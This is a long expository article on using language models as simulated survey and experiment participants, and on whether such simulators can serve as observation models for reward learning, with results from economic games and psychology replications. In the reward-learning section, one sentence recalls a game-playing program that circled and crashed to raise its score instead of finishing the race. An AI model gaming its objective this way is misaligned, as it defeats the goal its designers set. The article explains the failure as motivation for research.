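# Language models as simulated humans in behavioral science and reward learning

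## What is a simulated human, and what would reward learning want from one?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Much of that text records what people think, buy, fear and argue about. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used these models to produce the answers that human participants might give in surveys, economic games and psychology experiments. A language model used this way is called a simulator. A set of simulated respondents meant to represent a population is called a silicon sample, and a simulation of one person, built from data about them, is called a digital twin.

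The appeal of simulated humans is mostly practical, since human participants are slow and expensive to recruit, some groups are hard to reach, and people tire of long questionnaires. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a social simulation by its purpose, which is to produce accurate, verifiable data that a researcher could use as if they had come from human subjects. Researchers disagree about how close current models come to that, partly because they disagree about what counts as accurate.

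Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from their choices, ratings, corrections or words, so that a machine can act accordingly. Any such inference depends on an assumption about how wants turn into behavior, because people misread questions, get tired and pick things they later regret. The part of the system that contains this assumption is called the observation model. Designers have usually used a short formula for it, but a good enough simulator of people might work better.

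### How a simulation is built

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which a researcher gives the model a person's background characteristics, presents an experimental condition and asks how such a person would respond. The choices made at each step can change the result.

A researcher has to choose between a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, and a post-trained model, which has then been trained further to act as an assistant that follows instructions and gives useful answers. The better choice seems to depend on the request. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separate two requests that earlier work had treated as one. In emulation, the model answers as one participant many times, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states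 the whole distribution directly, for instance that 60% of Democrats would agree. The team put 59 survey questions about the economy to three base models and their post-trained versions. The base models came closer to the human distribution in every emulation comparison, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimation.

The base models did better than the post-trained ones, but they did not always beat an even spread of answers over the four options. One measure of error is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move for two distributions to match. For the largest pair of models in emulation, it averaged 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the post-trained one, while the even spread also scored 0.27. On a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, the base models beat the even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons.

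Binz, Akata and colleagues examined the same choice with far more data in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Their collection, Psych-201, holds transcripts of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants. They gave each model the transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to the participant's actual response, rather than sampling answers. Base models predicted responses better than post-trained models in almost every direct comparison, but the margins were small: the average standardized difference was 0.11 against models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 against models trained to reason step by step. The pattern may also depend on how much people disagree. In *SimBench* (2025), base models tended to be more accurate on questions where human answers were spread out, and instruction-tuned models on questions where most people gave the same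 answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that developers do not release the base versions of their frontier models, so researchers do not always have the choice.

The persona prompt tells the model whom to answer as. It can be very short. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) varied only the participant's title and surname, such as Ms. Olson or Ms. Wagner. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) used a line of political identity, such as "You are a socialist". Some digital twins use a much longer prompt, starting from the transcript of an interview that lasted an hour or more. A post-trained model can take a persona as an instruction, but a base model needs a document to continue, such as an interview in which the participant has already mentioned being a Republican.

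A persona prompt does not always make a model respond like the person it describes. Anthis and colleagues warn that a phrase like "a 40-year old Hispanic man" may steer the model toward text about ethnicity, such as a blog post, rather than toward what such a man would say. Binz and colleagues added age, gender, nationality, education and other details to their transcripts and found almost no change in how well the models predicted individual responses. Personas could still improve a simulated population as a whole, even if they don't improve predictions for individuals.

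The study materials follow. For a survey, these are the question and its options. One scenario that Horton and colleagues use comes from a 1986 paper by Daniel Kahneman and others. A hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. The respondent rates the increase on a four-point scale from very unfair to completely fair. An experiment with several stages needs a program to run it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, an experimenter tells participants to give another person electric shocks. Aher and colleagues wrote software for this study that described the room and the panel of switches and let the model write what the participant did. The software then worked out from that text what should happen next, and continued the record until the participant stopped or the switches ran out.

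The most direct way for the researcher to then get answers from the model is to sample them. The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1, the model draws words according to its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely word. In the snow shovel experiment, Horton and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and collected 100 answers for every combination of four new prices and six political identities, or 2,400 in all.

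Where the options are fixed, the researcher can skip the sampling and read the probabilities themselves. Let *s* be the prompt and c₁ to cₖ the permitted answers. The simulated share for answer i is

P(cᵢ | s) / Z, where Z = P(c₁ | s) + … + P(cₖ | s).

Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36. The remaining 0.10 goes to text that gives neither answer, so Z is 0.90 and the simulated split is 60/40. Aher and colleagues call Z the validity rate. They reworded each prompt until Z was close to 1 before looking at the outcomes, so that they could not adjust the wording to get the result they hoped for.

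Other methods force the model to output one permitted option, ask it to state a probability for every option, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on four political surveys from the United States and Germany, producing 32 million simulated answers. Forcing a choice did best overall at matching individual respondents, and stated probabilities gave the most consistent match to subgroups. Reading the probability of the first word, a popular shortcut, did poorly. All ten models were post-trained, so the result is weak evidence about reading probabilities from a base model. The model is still only one part of a simulator, since the same model with the same personas can look good or bad depending on how the researcher collects the answers.

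Last, the researcher compares the simulated answers with human ones. The comparison is fair only if the model's training text did not include the human results. Aher and colleagues require this because a model might otherwise repeat the published finding, but they admit that it is hard to enforce with models that other people have trained. The presence of a study's results in the training text is called contamination. It is a particular worry with famous experiments, which are also the ones researchers most like to simulate.

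### *Homo silicus*

A researcher can treat a simulator as a cheap source of answers or as a theory. Economists have long worked with *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person. They give this person money, information and preferences, describe a situation, and deduce what the person would do. Horton and colleagues propose *Homo silicus* as a counterpart. They describe a language model as an implicit computational model of people, which a researcher can run instead of solving equations. The first draft of their paper, from 2023, relied on versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete, and the 2026 version uses dozens of newer models. The paper quotes the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1980 that theoretical economics should supply artificial economies as laboratories for testing policies that would be too expensive to try in real ones. Other researchers were doing similar work around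 the time of the 2023 draft, including Aher's group and a team led by Lisa Argyle, which gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of survey respondents.

Horton and colleagues point to two kinds of training data that could teach a language model how people behave: ordinary writing in which people haggle, complain about prices and weigh up job offers, and published social science, which states many regularities of behavior outright. The training objective also pushes the model to match how often people say different things. The penalty for each prediction grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next word shrinks, so the model minimizes its average penalty by predicting the true frequencies. If six in ten passages of a certain kind continue with "unfair", the model does best by giving that word a probability of 0.6, and would do worse by putting all its probability on "unfair".

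Those frequencies describe writing, which Horton and colleagues acknowledge is a filtered record of behavior because people choose what to post, journals choose what to print, and developers choose what to train on. It is less clear how much post-training helps. Horton and colleagues say it makes models reliably follow a persona or a stated motive, while Binz and colleagues find that it makes the models' probabilities match human behavior less closely. They could both be right, since following an instruction to be selfish is a different skill from reproducing the mix of selfishness and generosity in a real group of people.

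What *Homo silicus* offers over a conventional model is range. An equation that describes how one player weighs another's payoff in a two-person game has nothing to say about a game for three, or about what changes if the players are friends. A language model will take any situation that someone can put into words. The price is that nobody can inspect its assumptions as one can inspect an equation's. Horton and colleagues accordingly treat their simulations as a way to explore and to choose among ideas, and hold that results about real people still need confirmation from real people. (They also disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the site that hosts their simulation code.)

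### Five standards of accuracy

Claims that a model "replicates human behavior" can mean different things. Hullman and colleagues catalogue the checks researchers have used, and five of them can be roughly ranked by strictness. The first three concern treatment effects, which are the differences that experimental conditions make to the average response, such as how much more people donate after reading one appeal than after reading another.

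If three appeals raise donations among human participants by 2, 4 and 6 points, a simulator gets the direction right by predicting an increase for each. This is an easy test, because a simulator that predicted an increase for every appeal, effective or not, would also pass. A simulator gets the ranking right if it predicts the largest increase for the third appeal and the smallest for the first, which is enough for a charity that only wants to know which one to send.

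Now suppose the simulated effects are 4, 8 and 12. Their direction and ranking are right, and their correlation with the human effects is 1.0, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But each effect is twice as large as the human one. A researcher who used the simulation to decide how many people to recruit would recruit only about a quarter of the number needed, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it. So a high correlation between simulated and human effects, a common headline figure in this literature, doesn't show that the simulated effects are the right size.

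The fourth standard is distributional accuracy, which is how closely the spread of simulated answers, not just their average, matches the spread of human answers. If 60% of people accept an offer and 40% refuse it, but every simulated respondent accepts, the simulation gets the majority answer right but misses everyone who refuses, and the total variation distance is 0.4. This kind of failure is easy to produce. In the snow-shovel simulation, about half of the combinations of price and politics gave the same answer all 100 times. Averages can hide the problem completely. If half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, a simulator that always answers 3 gets the mean exactly right with an answer that no one in the population gave.

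The fifth standard is the match to an individual, and it can conflict with the fourth. In the 60/40 population, a simulator that predicts "accept" for everyone is right about 60% of the individuals. One that gets the distribution right but assigns the acceptances and refusals at random is right about only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so the simulator with the worse distribution has the higher accuracy. Scoring the probability given to each real answer, as Binz and colleagues do, avoids this. Under that rule, a simulator that puts 95% on "accept" for everyone does worse than a coin toss, because it is heavily penalized for giving only 5% to the answer that 40% of people chose. People also do not always repeat their own answers, which limits how accurate a simulator can be. Some studies therefore divide a digital twin's accuracy by the rate at which participants agree with themselves two weeks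 later.

Researchers also ask judges whether they can tell simulated text from human text, ask experts whether results look plausible, or compare simulated choices with the predictions of economic theory. These softer checks carry less weight here. A transcript that passes for human is little evidence of how often people would do the same thing, and close agreement with a theory of rational choice can be a bad sign, because people often depart from it.

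### What reward learning needs

It is hard to write down exactly what a machine should aim for. One program learning to play a boat-racing game never finished the course because it could score more by going in circles and crashing. Reward learning tries to avoid such mistakes by inferring the goal from people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common version. A person sees two examples of behavior and says which is better. The system uses many such comparisons to fit a reward function (a rule that gives each behavior a score), and the machine then trains to score highly. This approach played a large part in turning language models into assistants.

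What the person wants is a latent preference: nobody observes it directly, and the system has to work it out from behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a great many kinds of behavior can serve as evidence. When someone switches off a robot, that person could have left it running and chose not to, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. The same act can mean more or less depending on what else the person could have done, which is why the context belongs in the calculation. The rule for updating is Bayes' rule:

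P(preference | feedback, context) ∝ P(feedback | preference, context) × P(preference)

After a person gives feedback, the probability that they have a certain preference is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is the observation model, which Kaufmann and colleagues call the human feedback model. It gives the likelihood that someone with that preference would give that feedback in that situation. The second is the prior, or how probable the preference seemed before the feedback. The standard observation model is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often.

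For example, suppose an assistant is used to infer whether a user prefers short or detailed replies, and it starts with a 50% probability for each. It shows the user two drafts, and the user picks the detailed one. Assume that people who like detail pick such a draft 80% of the time, and that people who like brevity pick it 40% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The probability that this user likes detail then rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%.

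A simulator with the flaw from the earlier example, which turns a 60/40 split into 100/0, would predict that people who like brevity never pick the detailed draft. If the user picks that draft once, the assistant becomes certain that the user likes detail. No later evidence can reverse this, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. In a survey, the same flaw would have left the majority answer correct.

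Of the five standards, then, the fourth matters most for reward learning, which needs a stricter form of it than survey research does. Reward learning requires a full distribution of responses, including rare ones, for each preference a person might have. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) already uses this idea on a small scale. A language model estimates how likely an action would be under each candidate preference, with a separate query for each, and the estimates are combined using Bayes' rule.

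### Why predicting people is not enough

A simulator that predicts everything a person does may still not reveal what the person wants, because several different sets of preferences can lead to the same behavior. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes the hope for reward learning in its simplest form: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to them. The second step is the hard one, because it requires working back from behavior to preferences, while a simulator only predicts behavior from a person and a situation.

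The 60/40 split could arise in at least three ways. In the first, 60% of people prefer option A and everyone chooses what they prefer. In the second, 80% prefer A, but everyone picks the wrong option a third of the time. In the third, only 40% prefer A and everyone chooses the opposite of what they want. The third explanation is absurd, but the data do not rule it out. A simulator that reproduced the split perfectly would be consistent with all three, and a machine that chose A to give the majority what it wants would be wrong under the third.

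*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Even a learner that knows exactly how the person acts in every situation can't identify the reward function from behavior alone, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behavior. The person might be a perfect optimizer who wants exactly what they do, a perfect anti-optimizer who wants the reverse, or someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit.

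This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of data could single out one answer. Scientists usually handle this by preferring the simplest explanation, and the paper's title refers to the failure of that approach here. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the three odd explanations are among the simplest available, simpler than any realistic account of a person with goals and particular weaknesses. They also argue that every realistic account has a counterpart, about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

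Reward learning could still work despite this result, which applies to a learner that has only observations and a bias toward simplicity. Such a learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that people usually choose what they prefer, except when they are tired or in a hurry. Ordinary surveys and experiments cannot supply these assumptions because they record a participant's age, party and answers, but not what the participant really wanted. For the same reason, a simulator could meet all five standards of accuracy without anyone having tested the probability of the feedback given the preference, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule.

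Anthis and colleagues raise a related concern they call alienness, the possibility that a model matches human behavior on the surface through mechanisms that are nothing like human ones. This might not matter for forecasting an election, but it could matter for reward learning, because the learner relies on the model to behave correctly when the preference changes and everything else stays the same. A model that makes its predictions through nonhuman mechanisms might not do that.

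People do make this inference about one another every day. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans judge each other to be irrational and that these judgments often agree, and conclude that humans must share normative assumptions. Much of what people write consists of such judgments, about a friend who keeps going back to a bad job or a relative who bought the wrong car. A language model may have learned some of the shared assumptions from its training text, but a high score for predicting behavior would not show whether it had.

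## Do language models reproduce experiments in behavioral economics?

Behavioral economists study how people make decisions about money, often by having them play simple games for cash. These games are a good test of a simulator because researchers can compare its choices with those recorded from people and with the exact choices that theory predicts for a perfectly rational, selfish player. The games also matter to reward learning because economists use many of them to infer preferences from choices, such as whether someone shares money out of kindness or fear of the consequences of keeping it.

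### Early successes

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarizes evidence that human responders often reject offers below 20% of the total and that human proposers offer around 40% on average. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

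Aher and colleagues simulated the responder in a $10 ultimatum game. They used 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, and measured the probability that the model would continue the text with "accept" or "reject". The smallest of their five GPT models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. The largest, text-davinci-002, followed the human pattern, almost always accepting offers of $5 or more and rarely accepting $0 or $1.

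The same model also produced a large gender gap. Simulated men accepted $2 offers from women about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 offers from men about 20% of the time. Human studies have found gender differences in this game, but not consistently. If the model's gap only reflects a stereotype, it would distort any inference about preferences. A learner that relied on this model would predict that most women reject $2 from a man, so it would treat a woman's rejection as weak evidence that she cares about fairness, and a man's rejection of the same offer from a woman as much stronger evidence that he does.

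Horton and colleagues had similar success with survey scenarios. In the original snow shovel study, about 82% of respondents called the price increase unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 always did the same when it answered as someone on the left, and it was more tolerant of the increase when it answered as a conservative or a libertarian. This match is hard to judge because the original paper gives little information about the respondents beyond the fact that they lived in Toronto and Vancouver. Horton and colleagues guess that they leaned left.

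The team also checked whether GPT-4 was just repeating a famous result. They translated the question into ten languages, and had GPT-4 write ten new scenarios and ten more meant to break the pattern. Respondents on the left generally still judged more harshly, although in the translated versions "liberals" were slightly more tolerant than "moderates".

People also tend to prefer whichever option a question presents as the current state of affairs. In a 1988 experiment, respondents dividing a safety budget between cars and highways favored whichever split the question described as the existing one. Horton and colleagues gave five models 24 personas and presented each possible split as the status quo in turn. All five models showed the bias. The team estimated that the label multiplied the odds of choosing a split by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o. In another simulation, a minimum wage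 led employers to hire dishwashers with more experience at higher pay, which broadly matched how real employers had responded. These results mostly meet the weakest standard of accuracy, getting the direction of an effect right.

Models had more trouble reproducing results from the dictator game, which is like the ultimatum game except that the other player can't refuse the split. Horton and colleagues used six versions in which the dictator picks one of two splits, for instance 600 for themselves and 400 for the other player, or 300 and 700. Without a persona, the models did not choose as people had, even though the original paper was almost certainly in their training data. Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger combined payoff. When the prompt gave the models a motive, such as caring only about fairness, they followed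 it almost perfectly.

The team then looked for the mixture of selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded players whose combined choices best matched people's choices, and tested it on a set of two-stage games from the same study. The mixture did clearly better than models without personas, with a mean squared error of 0.094 against 0.182. But the square root of 0.094 is about 0.31, so the simulated share choosing an option was still typically wrong by about 30 percentage points.

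Fitting the mixture is a small example of reward learning because it infers motives from choices. The result depended on which model simulated the players. With the same human data, the estimated share of people who care only about equality was 10% using GPT-4o and zero using each of the other three models. In all four cases, the simulated players hardly ever depart from their motive, so a learner relying on them would mistake a fair-minded person's occasional lapse for a different motive.

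### The 11–20 money request game

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose a less familiar game for *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* because contamination is a particular risk with well-known ones. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game designed to measure how many steps ahead people think. A level-0 player asks for 20, the largest amount. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, hoping to collect 39 with the bonus of 20. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. The other player does not pay the bonus, so concerns about fairness should have little effect on the choice.

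Theory's prediction for this game is a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which neither player could do better by changing their own behavior. It can't consist of a single number. If everyone asked for 17, for example, it would pay to ask for 16. Players must therefore choose at random, with certain probabilities. Let p(n) be the probability that the other player asks for n. A request for n then earns, on average,

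n + 20 × p(n + 1).

A request for 20 always earns 20, because nobody can ask for 21. Players will only mix between requests that pay equally well, so every other request in use must also earn 20 on average:

- 19 + 20 × p(20) = 20, so p(20) = 5%
- 18 + 20 × p(19) = 20, so p(19) = 10%
- 17 + 20 × p(18) = 20, so p(18) = 15%
- 16 + 20 × p(17) = 20, so p(17) = 20%
- 15 + 20 × p(16) = 20, so p(16) = 25%

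These probabilities add up to 75%, so p(15) can be at most 25%. For 14 to be worth requesting, p(15) would have to be 30%. Even if 15 gets the full 25%, a request for 14 earns only 19 on average, so nobody requests less than 15 and p(15) is 25%.

Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students in Tel Aviv play the game for money. The students had not studied game theory.

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
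|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

About three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained the choice as one to three steps of reasoning. Those who went lower often said they had guessed. This matters for learning about a person from their request, because a request of 12 is more likely to come from someone who isn't thinking ahead at all than from someone who thinks eight steps ahead.

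In early 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. All except GPT-3.5 tended to answer 19 or 20, which takes one step of reasoning or none, while the most common human answer takes three. GPT-3.5's answers were more widely spread than the students'. None of the eight models matched the human distribution, and newer or larger models were not reliably closer to it.

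For a simulator that always asked for 19, the total variation distance from the students would be 0.88. For the equilibrium, it is 0.43, so the textbook agent describes the students poorly but is still about twice as close to them as this simulator would be. The simulator would also mislead anyone who used it to prepare for a game against real people. If everyone asked for 19, the best reply would be 18, which would earn 38. Against the actual students, 18 earns 20.4 on average, while 17 earns 23.

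Gao and colleagues also tried two variants of the game, and the models got the treatment effects wrong as well as the distributions of choices. In the first, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This led people to choose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played exactly as before, and GPT-3.5 moved toward 12. In the second, every request below 20 gives up the same amount of guaranteed money. People's choices barely changed, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly.

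The team then tried to make the models answer more like people. Asking them to think step by step mostly didn't help, and neither did giving them personas built from the demographic details of 143 real respondents. The language of the prompt changed the results even though the rules stayed the same. GPT-4, for instance, reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English. When the prompt included a few sample answers, the models largely copied them. Giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the text of Arad and Rubinstein's paper brought their answers closer to people's, though the difference remained statistically significant.

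Only fine-tuning GPT-4o on the students' choices and explanations produced a distribution that a statistical test could not distinguish from the human one. This shows that the model could learn the distribution, but not that it could have predicted it, because the team compared the model with the same data it was trained on. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on data from many human experiments, gave varied answers in this game, but they still did not match people's.

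Contamination may explain why earlier studies had been more encouraging. Other researchers had found that language models think at least as many steps ahead as people in the beauty contest, a game that measures the same kind of reasoning. When Gao and colleagues asked their models to recite the instructions of both games, the models recited those of the beauty contest correctly 75–100% of the time and those of the 11–20 game almost never. This doesn't prove that memorization explains the earlier results, since the games differ in other ways. Some models also misread the rules. Both Claude models sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more, a mistake that later models may not make.

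### Markets and business decisions

In many real settings, people react to the results of one another's choices, so errors in a simulation can cancel out or build up. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, examined this with a laboratory market. Six players forecast the price of a good in each of 50 rounds, and they earn more for accurate forecasts. Their average forecast, f, largely determines the actual price:

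- positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (f + 3), plus a little noise
- negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − f), plus a little noise

If the average forecast is 70, the price is about 69.5 in the market with positive feedback, which resembles a stock market, where optimism pushes prices up. With the same forecast, the price is about 50.5 in the market with negative feedback, which resembles farming, where growers who expect high prices plant more and so bring prices down. Both markets have an equilibrium at 60, because an average forecast of 60 produces a price of 60.

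In negative-feedback markets, human groups usually settle on a price near 60 within ten rounds. In positive-feedback markets, they follow trends, and prices can swing widely. Simulations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced this contrast. With negative feedback, GPT-4 settled in 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 in about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced bubbles that lasted longer than human ones, while GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, as one human group did.

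The match depended on the setup. The researchers gave every simulated player the full history of prices, but varied how many rounds of its own earlier reasoning it received. GPT-4's markets never settled when players received only one round, but did settle when they received three. Testing only one of these settings could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the model. The simulated players also differed less from one another than the human players did.

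In one GPT-3.5 market, a bubble stopped growing when a player forecast a price 2.5 euros lower than in the previous round, even though the player's written reasoning for that round described a further rise. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the randomness of the model's output. People's words and actions also differ, but usually for reasons such as embarrassment or second thoughts. A reward learner that uses both a person's words and actions has to model how the two differ in people, which it can't learn from random noise in a simulator.

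Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) made the widest comparison in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. They gave 11 models the tasks from nine experiments in operations management, the study of business decisions such as how much stock to order. The human data came from a large replication project that had repeated each experiment at several sites. The team counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the right direction. Larger models usually did better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced seven of the nine experiments, while the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced three. Experiments in which four participants had to take account of one another were the hardest to reproduce.

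The researchers then compared the full distributions using the Wasserstein distance. If each set of answers were a pile of sand along a number line, this would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much sand has to move and how far. For two equally large sets of numbers, one can sort both from smallest to largest, pair them off and average the gaps:

W = (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

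Suppose four people order 10, 10, 20 and 20 units, and a simulator orders 15 every time. The averages are identical, but the Wasserstein distance (W) is 5. If the simulator orders 11, 11, 19 and 19 instead, W falls to 1. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, in both cases because no simulated order exactly equals a human one. The Wasserstein distance is often the better measure for quantities and prices, where a close answer should score better than a distant one.

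By this measure, all 11 models differed clearly from people. In one task, people order too little of a high-profit product. Nearly every model reproduced this bias, but even the strongest models ordered only a few different quantities, while people's orders varied widely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the distances between models and people come mainly from this lack of spread. Raising the temperature widened the spread but also produced more unusable answers. Asking one model to explain its reasoning before answering usually brought it closer to people, though in some experiments it moved the model much further away.

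A model could also reproduce a bias but get its size wrong. In a forecasting task, the researchers estimated how strongly participants adjusted their forecasts after an error, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the error. The ideal value was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People scored 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted in the stable market and slightly underreacted in the unstable one. GPT-4 scored 0.16 and 0.33. It showed both biases, but it was closer to the ideal than people were in the stable market and much further from it in the unstable one. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more rational than people on average, but this may not hold for a particular task.

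### Do stronger models play more like people?

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with two small ones. The first test measures consistency by having a player repeatedly divide points at changing exchange rates. A score of 1 means that a stable set of preferences could explain every choice. Human averages in comparable studies range from about 0.86 to 0.98, while the two large models scored between 0.994 and 1.

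A model can make consistent choices without being selfish. GPT-4o gave away half the money every time it played the dictator game, which is more than people give on average. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs, which few people would do. The large models' choices also varied much less than people's. The spread of human choices was 0.231, compared with 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. The small Llama model's spread was close to the human figure, at 0.218, but its choices were often less typical of people.

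Even so, GPT-4o passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test in every game. They draw one answer from the model and one from a person, then check which is more common among people. A model that always gives the most popular human answer will do very well, so passing is weak evidence that a model reproduces the distribution of human answers.

Older models also failed to reproduce the effect of larger stakes on cooperation. *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either keeps a sum of money or gives it up so that the other player receives double. Japanese students had cooperated less as the sum grew. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 instead cooperated most in whichever game came first in the prompt and least in whichever came last, whatever the sums.

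The same team's 2026 study covers ten models, including several from 2025. It is based on an experiment in northeast India in which the largest stake, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Participants offered only 19% of the stake on average in the ultimatum game, probably because the instructions pointed out that a responder who wanted money should accept any offer. The models received nearly the same instructions and also played a dictator version.

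| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more when the other player can refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| People in India | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
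| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

Stronger reasoning did not move the models in a consistent direction. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, came closest to the textbook agent. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, even though one of its reasoning transcripts includes the facts that responders often reject low offers and that proposers tend to offer 30–40%. GPT-5.1 also distinguished between the two games, but it offered more than twice as much as the human participants. Making this distinction was not a reliable sign of a stronger model, since GPT-3.5 mostly made it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

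Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human average almost exactly, but its offers rose and fell irregularly as the stakes grew, while human offers declined. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a steady decline, and its offers were about a tenth the size of the human ones. Polachek and colleagues also found that most models offered more when the prompt repeated the instruction to respond like a human. Several had already offered more than people did, so the reminder moved them further from the human results. Newer models may do better, but these results give no reason to expect that general improvements in reasoning will be enough.

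The designer's choice among these models would matter a great deal for reward learning. Suppose a person offers 20% in the ultimatum game under these instructions, which is close to the human average. A learner that treated GPT-5.1's behavior as normal would infer that this person is unusually selfish, while one that relied on DeepSeek-R1 would infer that they are unusually generous or unusually afraid of rejection. Economists can separate generosity from fear by comparing the two games, because people usually offer more when the other player can refuse. A learner that relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o would predict the opposite and would have difficulty explaining ordinary human behavior.

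## Do they reproduce findings about human judgment and choice?

Economic games come with an exact theoretical prediction for each choice, but most psychology experiments don't. Many are scenario experiments, in which participants read about an invented situation and say what they would think or do. For example, participants might read about a manager who makes a mistake and then either apologizes or doesn't, and say how much they trust the manager. Scenario experiments suit language models because the human participants also work only from text and don't need to have lived through the situation.

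### Large replications

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran published scenario experiments with language models as the participants. The 2025 revision covers 156 experiments and three models that are now old: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They analyzed main effects and interactions separately. A main effect is the difference one condition makes on its own, such as an apology raising trust. In an interaction, the effect of one condition depends on another, as when an apology raises trust only if the mistake was minor.

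The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions. A replication in media psychology found a similar gap. It used more than 19,000 personas running on Claude 3.5, which reproduced 76% of main effects but only 68% of all 133 effects tested, according to the literature review *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025).

These rates look less impressive because, in Cui's study, the models also produced a significant effect 68–83% of the time when the human participants had shown none. The models were therefore about as likely to produce an effect that people had not shown as to reproduce one that they had. A researcher would have learned very little from a significant simulated effect about whether a human study would find one. Cui and colleagues allow that some of these effects could be real but hidden by noise in the human data, though they also see a risk that the models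 exaggerate effects.

The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones, as measured by Fisher's *z*, a rescaled correlation. A human correlation of 0.20 would become about 0.38 if its *z* doubled and 0.54 if it tripled. Ning Li, who led the research, suggests in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that this happens because the simulated answers vary too little. Each simulated participant is another call to the same model, so answers within a condition are unusually alike.

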